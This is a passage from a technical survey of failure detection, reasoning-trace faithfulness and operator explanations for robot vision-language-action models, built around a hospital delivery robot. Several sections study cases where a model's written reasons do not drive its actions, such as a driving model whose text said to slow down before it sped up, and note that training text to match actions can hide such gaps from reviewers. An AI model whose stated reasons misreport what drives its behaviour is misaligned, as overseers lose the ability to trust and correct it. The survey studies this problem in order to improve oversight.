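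The detector uses the same thresholds throughout a run. Seligmann and colleagues rejected thresholds that change over time because some of their tasks varied greatly in length. With such thresholds, if a hospital robot waited two minutes for a lift, the software would compare its score with those of robots that had already reached the laboratory.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried to find the moment when a failure begins. SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even the first few, when the robot may still be doing well. FailureSpot first trains on rough labels calculated from the movements, assuming that large or inconsistent ones suggest trouble. It then picks the runs it is least certain about, and people mark where the failure starts in them. These were 15% of the runs on the training tasks.

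Ma and colleagues calculated AUROC for individual time steps on unseen LIBERO tasks. For π0, FailureSpot reached 0.91, compared with 0.77 for SAFE. For OpenVLA, it scored 0.67, slightly below SAFE's 0.68, possibly because OpenVLA plans one movement at a time and has no overlapping plans to compare. Without the human labels, using only the rough ones, FailureSpot's AUROC for π0 was 0.31, so failing moments usually scored lower than normal ones. π0 often failed by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which a rule based on large, inconsistent movements would tend to miss.

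This study also suggests that detectors need training on many tasks. SAFE's simpler version scored 0.55 at identifying failed OpenVLA runs on unseen tasks, compared with the 0.73 that Gu and colleagues reported. Ma and colleagues had trained it on three tasks and tested it on seven, while Gu and colleagues had trained it on seven and tested it on three.

A robot can often work in unfamiliar conditions, as Römer and colleagues also found. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA under seven kinds of change, including new lighting, camera positions and object layouts. It still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 runs, so an alarm for every unfamiliar scene would have been wrong more than half the time. Their system detects from the opening image and instruction whether and how conditions have changed. If so, it predicts failure from the kind of change, the movements so far and a running average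 of the activations. After 60 movements, its AUROC on tasks left out of training was 0.85.

That figure assumes the failure predictor is always on. In the full design, it switches on only if the first stage detects a change. The first stage missed 39% of the changes in object layout, so the robot would have had no failure score on those runs.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a detector called VLA-TuG that also identifies the likely type of failure. They trained it on the steps before each failure and left out the steps after it, reasoning that a robot looks different after it has dropped an object than when it is about to drop one. In a large set of simulated tasks, three other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average. FailureSpot instead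 labels the steps before a failure as normal and those after it as failure. This suits finding when a failure started, but gives less reason to expect an early warning.

VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet two targets, one for false alarms and one for failures caught early. If the calibration data cannot support both, the procedure returns no threshold. With false alarms limited to 20% and a target of catching 35% of failures early, it returned a threshold in only 7 of 14 test splits. With false alarms limited to 10%, it returned no threshold in half of the splits, even for a target of 10%.

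| Detector | Data it needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs | One score for many tasks |
| VLA-FAIL | Training demonstrations and calibration runs | No need for failures |
| FailureSpot | Recorded runs, some with the start of failure marked | When the failure began |
| VLA-Scope | Runs under each kind of change, with outcomes | What changed, and whether it matters |
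| VLA-TuG | Runs with the time and type of each failure | Type of failure, and a limit on missed failures |

The published scores don't reliably rank these detectors because the studies used different controllers, tasks and measures. When Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt FailureSpot from its description and tested it on their largest set of simulated tasks, their version was much worse than SAFE at detecting failures early.

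### Naming the type of failure

An alarm alerts staff that they need to intervene, but doesn't show them how. The hospital robot should try again if its gripper is about to miss a tube, but someone should check the order if its arm is heading for the wrong locker.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested whether activations could make this distinction. They trained a VLA on eight tasks for a real arm and recorded 399 runs, of which 254 failed. They used Gemini, a language model, to classify each failure from the videos as one of ten types, such as a failed grasp, a wrong object or no progress. They then merged rare types until five remained, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Because failed grasps made up 57% of all failures, they averaged the accuracy over the types.

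| Four versions of VLA-TuG on the real arm | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Type named at the first alarm | 54–57% | 13–22% |
| Type named at the true moment of failure | 66–70% | 11–16% |

On unseen tasks, the detector did no better than guessing. Knowing the exact moment of failure didn't help, so poor timing wasn't the main obstacle. The results in the first row leave out failures that raised no alarm. The main version's top three guesses included the true type 70% of the time, compared with the 60% expected from picking three of the five types at random.

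Results were somewhat better in simulation. On unseen tasks, the four versions picked the right type out of seven in 17% to 30% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing. The simulated data covered 218 tasks, which may have helped. An operator still couldn't rely on labels that are wrong at least 70% of the time.

Even a correct label would describe only what happened. A "failed grasp" could result from a wrong estimate of the tube's position, from two modules using different positions for it, or from a rule that limits the arm's force. An engineer would need the robot's other records to find out which.

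### When failures are rare

The share of alarms that are right depends on how often the robot fails. Let π be the share of runs that fail, T the share of failures that the detector catches, and F the share of good runs that raise a false alarm. Then

P(failure | alarm) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of good runs. The table shows what happens over 1,000 runs.

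| Runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row and would have the same AUROC. Studies of failure detection usually include many failures because researchers need them for training and testing. Half of Gu and colleagues' runs on a real arm failed. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that the minimum share of VLA-TuG's alarms that should be right is 58% to 71%, depending on the chosen limits, but about 58% of their calibration runs failed. If 5% of runs failed, the limits that give 71% would guarantee a minimum of only about 8%.

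If one operator watched 20 hospital robots that each made 50 deliveries a day, and 5% of deliveries failed, the detector's 90% catch rate would leave five failures a day undetected. It would also raise 140 alarms a day, 95 of them false. At two minutes per alarm, the operator would spend more than four and a half hours a day on checks, including over three hours on robots that were doing fine. They might reasonably start to dismiss alarms without looking, and would then miss failures that the detector had caught.

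False alarms would have to fall from 10% of good runs to under 5% for half of the alarms to be right at the same catch rate. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. The hospital could instead have the robot pause for a few seconds after a first alarm, run a second check, and call the operator only if that check also signals a failure. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 real failures and only 9 or 10 of the 95 false alarms, so about 81% of calls would be right. Two detectors that read the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so the second check should use something else, such as a weight sensor in the locker.

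### Does the score measure uncertainty?

The training labels record only whether each run succeeded, so the detector can use anything in the activations that tends to accompany failure. A high failure score therefore may not mean that the robot is unsure.

Some of the evidence from SAFE fits this simpler explanation. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, its arm often moved into odd positions and out of the camera's view, and activations from failures in different tasks formed one cluster. A detector could recognise that cluster by the arm's absence from the image. SAFE's detector also predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first time step, before the robot had done much, perhaps by recognising a difficult starting scene. In other runs, OpenVLA missed an object but still moved to where it should have put the object down. The detector's score rose although nothing in the robot's behaviour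 suggested doubt, and the activations may have contained little more than the image of an empty gripper.

An uncertain controller probably does fail more often, so a score that measured uncertainty would also predict failure. A high AUROC is therefore consistent with both explanations. To separate them, engineers need runs in which uncertainty and failure do not go together. They could measure uncertainty independently by comparing two copies of the controller, as Römer and colleagues did, and then apply the finished detector to cases like these:

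| Test | Two copies of the controller | Outcome | Score if it measures uncertainty | Score if it recognises signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task under unfamiliar lighting | Disagree | Success | High | Low |
| Familiar scene with the tray just out of reach | Agree | Failure | Low | High |

An easier test is to use a detector that receives only the arm's position, its recent movements and the time elapsed, the same kind of baseline that probes need. In a version of this test by Zhu and colleagues, leaving out the running average of activations lowered AUROC after 60 movements from 0.85 to 0.79, so the movements and the kind of change accounted for most of the detector's ability to rank runs.

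Until engineers have tested a detector in this way, they should log its output as "similarity to past failures", along with the threshold at that moment and the detector's version. If the label were "uncertainty: high" instead, an engineer might add a second camera when the problem was that the tray was too far away.

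## Comparing a robot's stated reasons with its actions

A failure score warns an operator without giving a reason. Some robots also write reasons in ordinary language before they move. If the hospital robot wrote "the tube is in the gripper, so I will put it in the locker", a nurse could understand that without training. But the sentence alone would not show whether it was related to the arm's movement.

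### Writing before acting

A reasoning VLA produces a reasoning trace, meaning text or other readable steps, before it acts. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format called embodied chain-of-thought. Before each action, the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, names a movement and lists what it has detected in the image. The trace runs to hundreds of tokens, while the action takes about seven.

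Other models write less often. The one that Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained writes its whole plan, the steps it has finished and the next step. It then moves until it outputs a marker that starts another round of writing. The researchers trained it to reduce a combined error:

error = 0.5 × text error + 0.5 × movement error

Neither term measures whether the movement depends on the text. The network still receives the camera image and the instruction when it computes the movement, and these usually determine both the text and the movement. Suppose that in every demonstration with a tube and an open locker, the text mentions the locker and the arm goes there. The network can then reduce both errors by learning to predict each output from the image, without using the text to choose the movement.

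Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, found signs of this. They trained π0.5 on embodied chain-of-thought and on short subtask labels, then measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to a computation. With both formats, the part that generates movements gave most of its attention to the image and little to the text. Attention doesn't prove what caused a movement, so they treat it as a clue.

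### Agreement and dependence

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied models that drive cars. Before planning a path, their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names it with labels such as "lane keeping". A judge can then check five pairs for agreement:

- the scene and the description;
- the description and the justification;
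- the justification and the label;
- the label and the path;
- the justification and the path.

A faithful trace would pass all five checks if the judge made no mistakes. But a trace can also pass without affecting the path, if the words and the path come from the image through separate processes.

Testing whether a robot's actions depend on its stated reasons requires changing the text of those reasons. For example, an engineer could replace "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a car's trace while keeping the camera images the same. The car should turn right if its policy is faithful, but if it stays in its lane, the label did not determine the manoeuvre.

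Foutter and colleagues use this example to define faithfulness, and in their strictest formula the path depends only on the final label. A real car also needs its cameras to find the corner, so a practical test should check only whether the choice of manoeuvre follows the text.

Because such tests are hard to use as a training target, they trained their model for agreement instead. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the share of traces that passed all five checks rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. Training for path accuracy alone raised the share to 43.4%, and adding agreement made the path error about 4% larger than with accuracy training alone. Gemini judged the results, and the reward model was trained on Gemini's labels, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. In a separate check, Gemini matched the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on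 the pair.

The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's text and path both responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, a published driving model. A difference this small could easily be luck.

A contradiction between a model's stated reasons and its actions is more informative than agreement. In one of the edited scenes, the model trained only for path accuracy generated text calling for it to slow down, then sped up, so its stated reasons did not determine its speed. If it had slowed down, it would still have been unclear whether the stated reasons were the cause.

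### Overwriting the trace

Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave π0.5 traces that conflicted with what it had learned to do in the same scene. After ordinary training on correct traces, its predicted movements changed little. They then replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated movement, and added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − d)²

Here d is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements, and m is a margin the researchers chose. If m is 0.3 and the prediction made with a contradictory trace differs from the demonstration by only 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is zero once the difference reaches 0.3.

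This teaches the model to abandon the demonstrated movement when the text contradicts it, but not to do what the text describes, because the data contains no demonstration of the alternative. An arm trained this way might respond to "put the tube in the tray" by stopping halfway to the locker. An overwriting test should therefore record where the arm went, as the tests with changed instructions did. The engineer should also try a reworded trace with the same meaning, because if that changes the destination too, the arm is reacting to the wording.

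Even without the penalty, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which predicts future camera images as well as movements, produced different movements when the traces conflicted. Puthumanaillam and colleagues suggest this is because its language component is larger, with 8 billion parameters compared with 2 billion in π0.5. The two models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the reason.

### Cutting the trace short

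Duan and colleagues tested dependence without writing any false text. They stopped the model after its first i reasoning steps, forced it to output an action A<sub>i</sub>, and compared that with the action A it produced after the full trace:

AF<sub>i</sub> = ‖A<sub>i</sub> − A‖₁

The formula adds the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If the early action is (2, 0, 1) and the final one is (3, 0, −1), the distance is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A large distance suggests that the missing steps affected the action.

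The distance, averaged over 1,000 time steps in the LIBERO simulator, was notably small when the model had written no reasoning. This suggests that the model would often have acted in much the same way without writing any. Duan and colleagues think the distance was small because they built the model from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

A large distance can also mislead, because half a trace, like an empty instruction, is an unusual input that might itself disturb the action. An engineer could check this by filling in the missing steps with a reworded version. If the meaning of those steps matters, the action should return to roughly what it was.

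Duan and colleagues developed the test while trying to make reasoning faster. In a set of recorded demonstrations, on average only 8.4% of the written plan changed from one time step to the next. Their system therefore reuses text from the previous step and generates all parts of the new trace in parallel. An asynchronous version outputs the action without waiting for the new text.

| Version | Success, simulation | Time per step | Success, real arm | Time per step |
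|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3% | 5.0 s | 64.0% | 5.6 s |
| Parallel | 80.0% | 2.2 s | 63.3% | 2.5 s |
| Asynchronous | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% | 0.7 s |

The asynchronous version generally scored lower on the truncation test, probably because its text lags behind its actions. In a log, the text next to a command may describe a later image than the one the command was based on, or the model may have finished writing it after the arm moved. The log should store the exact text the model used to generate each command and when the model wrote it.

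### Simulating movements before choosing one

A robot can also compare a movement with its stated plan before carrying it out. The system in *Do What You Say* works as follows:

1. The model writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts the result of each.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives the written step with images from before and after, and judges whether the result matches.
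4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The table shows success rates for models trained on the largest of the study's three datasets.

| Tasks | No reasoning | Reasoning, no check | Reasoning with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| New camera position and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |

Most failures came from the robot's movements, not its plans. For one model on familiar tasks, every written plan was correct. Someone reading only its traces would have known what the robot was supposed to do, but not that the arm had picked up cream cheese instead of the soup named in the text.

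The check enforces agreement, and it should also make the robot's action depend on the text, even if the text had no effect on the network's output. If someone replaced "soup" with "butter", GPT-4o should reject the sequences that pick up soup, and the robot would pick up the butter if any of the ten candidates did so. But the check can only choose among those candidates. With the smallest training set, it did not improve success on new combinations, which was 18% without it and 16% with it.

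Wu and colleagues report an average of 147 milliseconds per time step with one candidate and 347 with ten. Some waits could be much longer than the average, because each GPT-4o judgement took 7–10 seconds in the background. The robot carries out a sequence only after it passes, so a real robot could stand still for 7–10 seconds at every new step of its plan.

The tests also ran entirely in simulation, and the system used the same simulator to predict results, so its predictions were unusually accurate. A hospital would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the ward, and either would make mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object or missed partly hidden objects, and either error would matter if the object were a sample tube.

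### How far to rely on a trace

Staff can read traces without special tools, and a developer can store them without collecting the labelled runs that a probe needs. A trace can also include an expected result, which someone can later compare with what happened.

Reasoning traces can also improve performance. A trace in *ARC* has seven parts: the current state, why it matters, what follows from it, the intended effect, the next action, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. *ARC* used a vision-language model to write these traces for about 75,000 recorded demonstrations, then trained existing robot models on them. The project page reports that success on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 28.0% to 45.3% for π0.5 and from 36.8% to 48.8% for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. On real robots, π0.5 improved from 9.5% to 91.7%.

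When the robot is running, a separate model updates the trace about once a second, while the controller issues 15 actions a second. The trace is therefore an input that a developer can log and overwrite, much like the intermediate instructions in RT-H.

Better performance doesn't show that the stated reasons are the real ones. The labelling model wrote them afterwards from recordings of successful demonstrations, so they are plausible explanations of why each movement made sense. Text can also accompany better performance without causing it. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 pairs of responses from two versions of Alpamayo, and found that further training had often improved the car's path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

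Relying on traces could also lead an engineer to investigate the wrong fault. If the hospital robot writes "waiting for the person to pass" when a faulty bumper sensor has made the safety monitor stop the wheels, its text matches its behaviour, and the engineer could find the fault only from the record of which module issued the command. Training a model to make its text match its actions could make such cases harder to spot, because it removes contradictions that would have alerted someone but doesn't guarantee that the text causes the action.

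### Reasoning that nobody can read

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is the wrong medium for controlling a robot. A written step such as "complete the first subtask" covers many movements, so it gives little guidance on the next one, and words describe exact positions poorly. Their model instead produces up to two internal "thoughts", each encoded as 128 numbers, and uses them to plan 16 movements. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the correct movements from the same numbers, which encourages a code that more than one network can use.

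When researchers moved the objects in LIBERO tasks, the model succeeded in 39.3% of trials, compared with 26.8% for π0.5. On two real robots, its average success at subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than π0.5's.

The researchers inspected the thoughts using principal component analysis, which plots long lists of numbers along the directions in which they vary most. In one test, a robot was about to pick up green socks on its left when somebody threw them to its right. The plotted thoughts began close to those from runs with socks on the left and ended closer to those from runs with socks on the right. In another test, the thoughts stayed in one region of the plot while people threw in irrelevant objects, then moved when the green socks appeared.

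An inspector can use such plots to see that something has changed and which known runs the current one resembles. But they can't search the log for "locker" or notice a false statement such as "the door is open". They also can't replace one idea with another, although they could inject the numbers from a different run. Probes could recover only some of what a written trace would show. A hospital might accept this limitation for small corrections to a grasp but still require a written record of which tube the robot is carrying and where it is taking it.

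### A robot that talks to itself

An older kind of system produces its text from rules that people can read. In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) gave a Pepper robot "inner speech" that it spoke aloud while helping a person set a table. The robot stored rules of etiquette, such as that the napkin belongs on the plate. When the person asked it to put the napkin on the fork, it said this broke the rule and asked whether the person really wanted it. The person said yes, so the software raised the value of obeying. The robot replied, "Ok, I prefer to follow your desire", and started the action.

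The software matches each sentence against its rules, retrieves the next sentence from memory, speaks it and feeds it back in as though the robot had heard it. Because the sentences are part of the process that selects the action, there is much better reason to consider them faithful than there is for most VLA traces. Their wording is less informative, because a designer wrote "I prefer" and the phrase refers only to a number that the rule increased.

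Pipitone and Chella ran 30 trials with inner speech and 30 without, and 20 trials in each group involved a conflict or a malfunction.

| Measure | With inner speech | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the participant judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time to start the action | 59 s | 4 s |
| Average time to resolve a conflict | 47 s | 0.7 s |

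The comparison had only one participant, and it combined two changes, since the talking robot both narrated its reasoning and could ask the person what to do. The silent robot either stopped or broke the rule, and both counted as failures. A robot that asked one short question without narrating its reasoning might have done just as well in much less time. For example, the hospital robot could tell a nurse about the conflict by asking, "That route crosses the isolation ward. Should I go round?" instead of talking for a minute.

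### Distressed text in a log

When a large language model runs a robot, nobody writes the robot's sentences in advance. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models make a robot's high-level decisions, leaving out the vision-language-action (VLA) model that would control its movements. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding, and extra training for physical tasks did not raise their scores. Robots that run on such models will often get stuck, and their logs may contain whatever the model writes about it.

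Suppose the hospital robot's battery is at 3%, it has failed to dock four times, and its language model fills the log with pleas for help and talk of dying. If the log mentions the correct charge and the failed attempts, that information has probably reached the model. The emotional tone is much harder to interpret. A language model generates each word from the text so far, so one plea for help makes another more likely. The model also learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines losing power, and it may be continuing one of them.

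Engineers can find out what produces the alarmed tone and whether it affects the robot's behavior. They could replay the episode with the battery reading changed to 80%, or with an added request for short status reports. If the pleas continue at 80%, the low charge isn't sustaining them. They could also delete the alarmed sentences and see whether the model's next command changes. If it gives up on docking only when those sentences are present, the text is part of the fault and developers need to address it.

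None of these tests would settle whether the model feels anything. Its words are weak evidence either way, because a model trained on human descriptions of distress can produce similar text without being in distress. If the commands stay the same without the alarmed text, staff can diagnose the docking failure from the measured charge and the record of each attempt.

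## Answering an operator's questions

An operator shouldn't have to read a robot's log to find out why it has stopped. Software can look up the answer, and a language model can put it into words, but only if the robot has stored the relevant facts. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that without those facts, a language model may make something up.

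### What people ask and what the answers need

Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want to ask. The largest group, 21.4%, was about details of how the robot carried out the task. Another 12.6% were about what the robot could do, and 10.7% were about how well it had done. Novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about how it made decisions.

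Participants also rated how important their questions were, giving the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct. Why-questions, the focus of most research on explaining robots, ranked second from last among 12 categories. A nurse facing a stopped robot might rank them higher than someone watching a video, but a log that held only reasons for actions would leave most of the participants' questions unanswered.

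The table shows what a robot needs to store to answer five common questions.

| Question | What the log must hold | How software finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Current goal, step and status, and the steps in the plan | Look up the step and estimate progress |
| Why? | Goals, beliefs and preferences behind the step | Trace the step back through the plan |
| Why not the other thing? | Rejected options and the check that each one failed | Compare the chosen option with the expected one |
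| How sure are you? | A probability for each proposition, and how often similar figures were right | Look up the proposition in question |
| What would change your mind? | Limits, estimates, and a planner or predictor that can run again | Change one fact at a time and recalculate |

Archibald and colleagues estimate progress by dividing the agent's position in its plan by the plan's total length. An agent at the third of four entries is estimated to be 75% done. If that action fails and the agent reaches the second of five entries in a different plan, the estimate drops to 40%. Because the method counts entries rather than time, it could rate the hospital robot as 75% done with a long wait for the lift still ahead.

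The question "How sure are you?" has no single answer because a robot's confidence depends on the proposition. The screen should therefore show which proposition each confidence figure refers to, or let the operator choose one. A framework such as FaMSeC could supply the propositions to choose from.

The software can recalculate the robot's limits to find out what would change its choice. The detour, the trip to the dock and the 5% reserve together require 20% charge, so the robot could take the detour if it had 2 percentage points more. It could also continue if the person stepped aside. The screen should show the second option first, because an operator can ask someone to move but can't charge the robot in a corridor.

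In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich use a similar method to estimate a robot's chance of success. Programmers list the conditions that the robot's decision software relies on and write a checker for each one. A model trained on past attempts turns the checkers' results into a probability. The software then reverses one result and runs the model again.

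In one trial, a simulated robot arranging blocks had an estimated 5% chance of success. The software calculated that the chance would be 75% if the robot could grip the blocks as they were laid out. Later that condition was met, and the estimate rose to about 75%. Both 75% estimates came from the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that such attempts succeed 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues trained the model on only 47 attempts, and reversing one condition can produce a combination of conditions that none of those attempts contained. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

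### "Why are you not moving?"

To explain why the robot stopped, the software should first check which module stopped the wheels. The safety monitor may have stopped them, or the plan may have called for the robot to wait. If it was the monitor, the answer should give the monitor's reading and limit.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives rules for extracting an explanation of a step from a goal-plan tree. The explanation includes the goals above the step, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and any preference for the chosen option over other available ones.

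The hospital robot can carry the sample itself or give it to a nurse. If it carries the sample, it can drive past the person, take the side corridor or wait. The full explanation for waiting has six parts:

1. The robot's goal is to carry the sample to the laboratory.
2. Its locker was free, so it could load the sample.
3. The sample is not due for ten minutes, so there is time to wait.
4. Driving past the person would bring the robot within 1 m of them.
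5. The side corridor would leave 3% charge at the dock, and the minimum is 5%.
6. A nurse could take the sample, but the robot's settings prefer that it makes the delivery itself.

All six items are true, but the nurse who asked probably knows the first two. A contrastive explanation gives only what distinguishes the actual choice from the expected one. If the nurse asks why the robot is waiting instead of taking the side corridor, Winikoff's rules remove everything the two options have in common. The robot would be carrying the sample in its locker either way, so the rules remove items 1, 2 and 6.

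The rules keep items 3, 4 and 5 because they all concern the choice between waiting, passing and turning off. A designer could filter further and keep only the reason for rejecting the option the nurse named. The screen would then read, "Side corridor would leave 3% charge at the dock. Minimum is 5%."

The question "Why are you not moving?" doesn't name an alternative, so the software works out an answer for each option the robot had at that point and combines the answers. The result here is items 3, 4 and 5 again, which explain why the robot can't go forward or round and why it can wait.

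Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once a full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stayed roughly the same length, even as the full one grew.

The nurse might also ask why keeping 1 m away matters more than a blood sample. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) gives each rule a priority and a weight, so that software can answer this kind of question by citing the ranking the robot used. The robot will break a lower-priority rule any number of times to avoid breaking a higher-priority one. It uses the weights to trade off rules with the same priority. If arriving at the dock with too little charge has a weight of 3 and a late sample has a weight of 2, the robot accepts one late sample, but not two, to avoid one low-charge arrival.

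### When people want explanations and what helps them

Wang and colleagues asked the 33 participants in their kitchen survey when they wanted explanations, and had them rate six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The facts that mattered to the choice | 4.38 |
| Those facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
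| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

A screen that shows "Delivering sample" would therefore do little to help someone who wants to know why the robot has stopped. But the ratings measure how useful the explanations seemed, not whether they helped anyone act.

The researchers also wrote two algorithms for BDI robots, one of which determines when the robot should explain an action. For each action, it stores the actions that a user would expect next, and it triggers an explanation if the robot's next action isn't among them. It then adds that action to the list, which avoids repetition but could prevent an explanation that someone needs. If the robot stops for a person on Monday and explains why, it won't explain when it stops for low charge on Tuesday, because stopping is now on the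 list.

The other algorithm decides what to include by collecting the conditions behind the current plan and the plans above it, then listing the robot's next actions up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. For the robot that goes to the dishwasher before collecting the cups, it reports that the door is closed and that the robot will open it. It works less well for the waiting hospital robot, because a person has to clear the corridor. Unless a programmer has listed a clear corridor as an effect of waiting, the algorithm may list every remaining step of the delivery. It also leaves out the reasons for rejecting other plans, such as the low charge that ruled out the side corridor. The researchers built a software prototype but did not test either algorithm with users.

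Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. Participants recruited online read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the last two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Participants may have wanted to know why it was turning the pancake at all. A contrastive answer can fail in this way if the software guesses the wrong alternative, so letting the operator name one is safer.

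Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0–3.17 for full explanations. But the medians with no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from that. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence.

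More trust is useful only if the robot is trustworthy. The systems in this study were, so the results don't show whether either kind of explanation would help someone notice a mistake. A hospital should also test explanations of wrong decisions and count how often staff spot the error.

### The transparency model and uncertainty on screen

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what a robot or software agent should show the person working with it. It has three levels:

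- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the limits it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

Level 1 would show that the hospital robot is waiting with a sample, level 2 would add the 1 m rule and the charge limit, and level 3 would add the expected arrival time.

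*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on a screen. Each person used four versions of the display, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it.

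When the display included predictions, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better than with levels 1 and 2 alone. They also trusted the robot more and did not report a higher workload. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in understanding. Showing uncertainty as well, as a halo around icons, brought no further improvement.

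Other experiments found a benefit. The same review reports that information about uncertainty and sensor accuracy helped operators classify targets correctly, although they took longer and had a higher workload. The survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an experiment in which a robot's confidence indicator reduced both misuse (relying on the robot too much) and disuse (relying on it too little).

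The difference may come from what people could do with the information. A person classifying a target can look again when the software is unsure, whereas the squad experiment measured how well people followed the robot's state. A hospital could test this by showing operators that the side corridor has an 82% chance of being clear, and giving only some of them a button to order a scan. If the figure helps only those with the button, it should appear on screens where operators can act on it.

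### Showing uncertainty through motion

A person standing next to a robot arm may not be looking at a screen. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, tested whether an arm's movements could show how certain it is about its surroundings. They divided the gripper's motion into movement towards or away from the target and movement around it. If **v** is the gripper's velocity and **ĝ** is the direction to the target, then

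ρ = **v** · **ĝ**

is the rate at which the gripper approaches. It is positive when the gripper advances, zero when it pauses and negative when it retreats. Movement around the target suggests that the robot is looking for more information.

The researchers combined these movements into four animations of an arm reaching for an object. They showed all four together to 55 people, who chose a description for each from a list that also included "none" and "other".

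| Intended impression | Main features of the motion | Chose the intended impression | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach, one pause | 47 of 55 | – |
| Curious | Two pauses, turns of 20° to look from the side | 29 of 55 | Hesitant (13) |
| Hesitant | Slow approach, five pauses, three short retreats | 34 of 55 | Fearful (14) |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat, shivering | 38 of 55 | – |

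In a further test, the researchers changed one feature at a time and asked people which version gave the stronger impression. Thirteen of the 20 changes had a clear effect. For example, 54 people thought an arm that retreated five times looked more hesitant than an arm that retreated once, and one person disagreed.

Matching the animations to labels was probably easier than reading a single robot's motion in a ward, because people could compare all four and rule out labels they had already used. The researchers also set the movements by hand rather than basing them on an actual estimate of uncertainty. If a robot used such motions at the wrong times, people would still recognise the impression but be misled.

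Motion also can't show which fact is in doubt. An arm might hesitate because the robot is unsure that it has found a tube, or because it is unsure that the tray is clear, and a nurse would need to do something different in each case. The signal also takes time, with about 8 seconds of pauses in the hesitant animation and less than 2 in the confident one. A real fault can make an arm stop and retreat in the same way, so the log should record when the software added a movement as a signal. Otherwise, a developer could mistake it for a sign that the planner keeps switching plans.

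### Operators, developers and investigators

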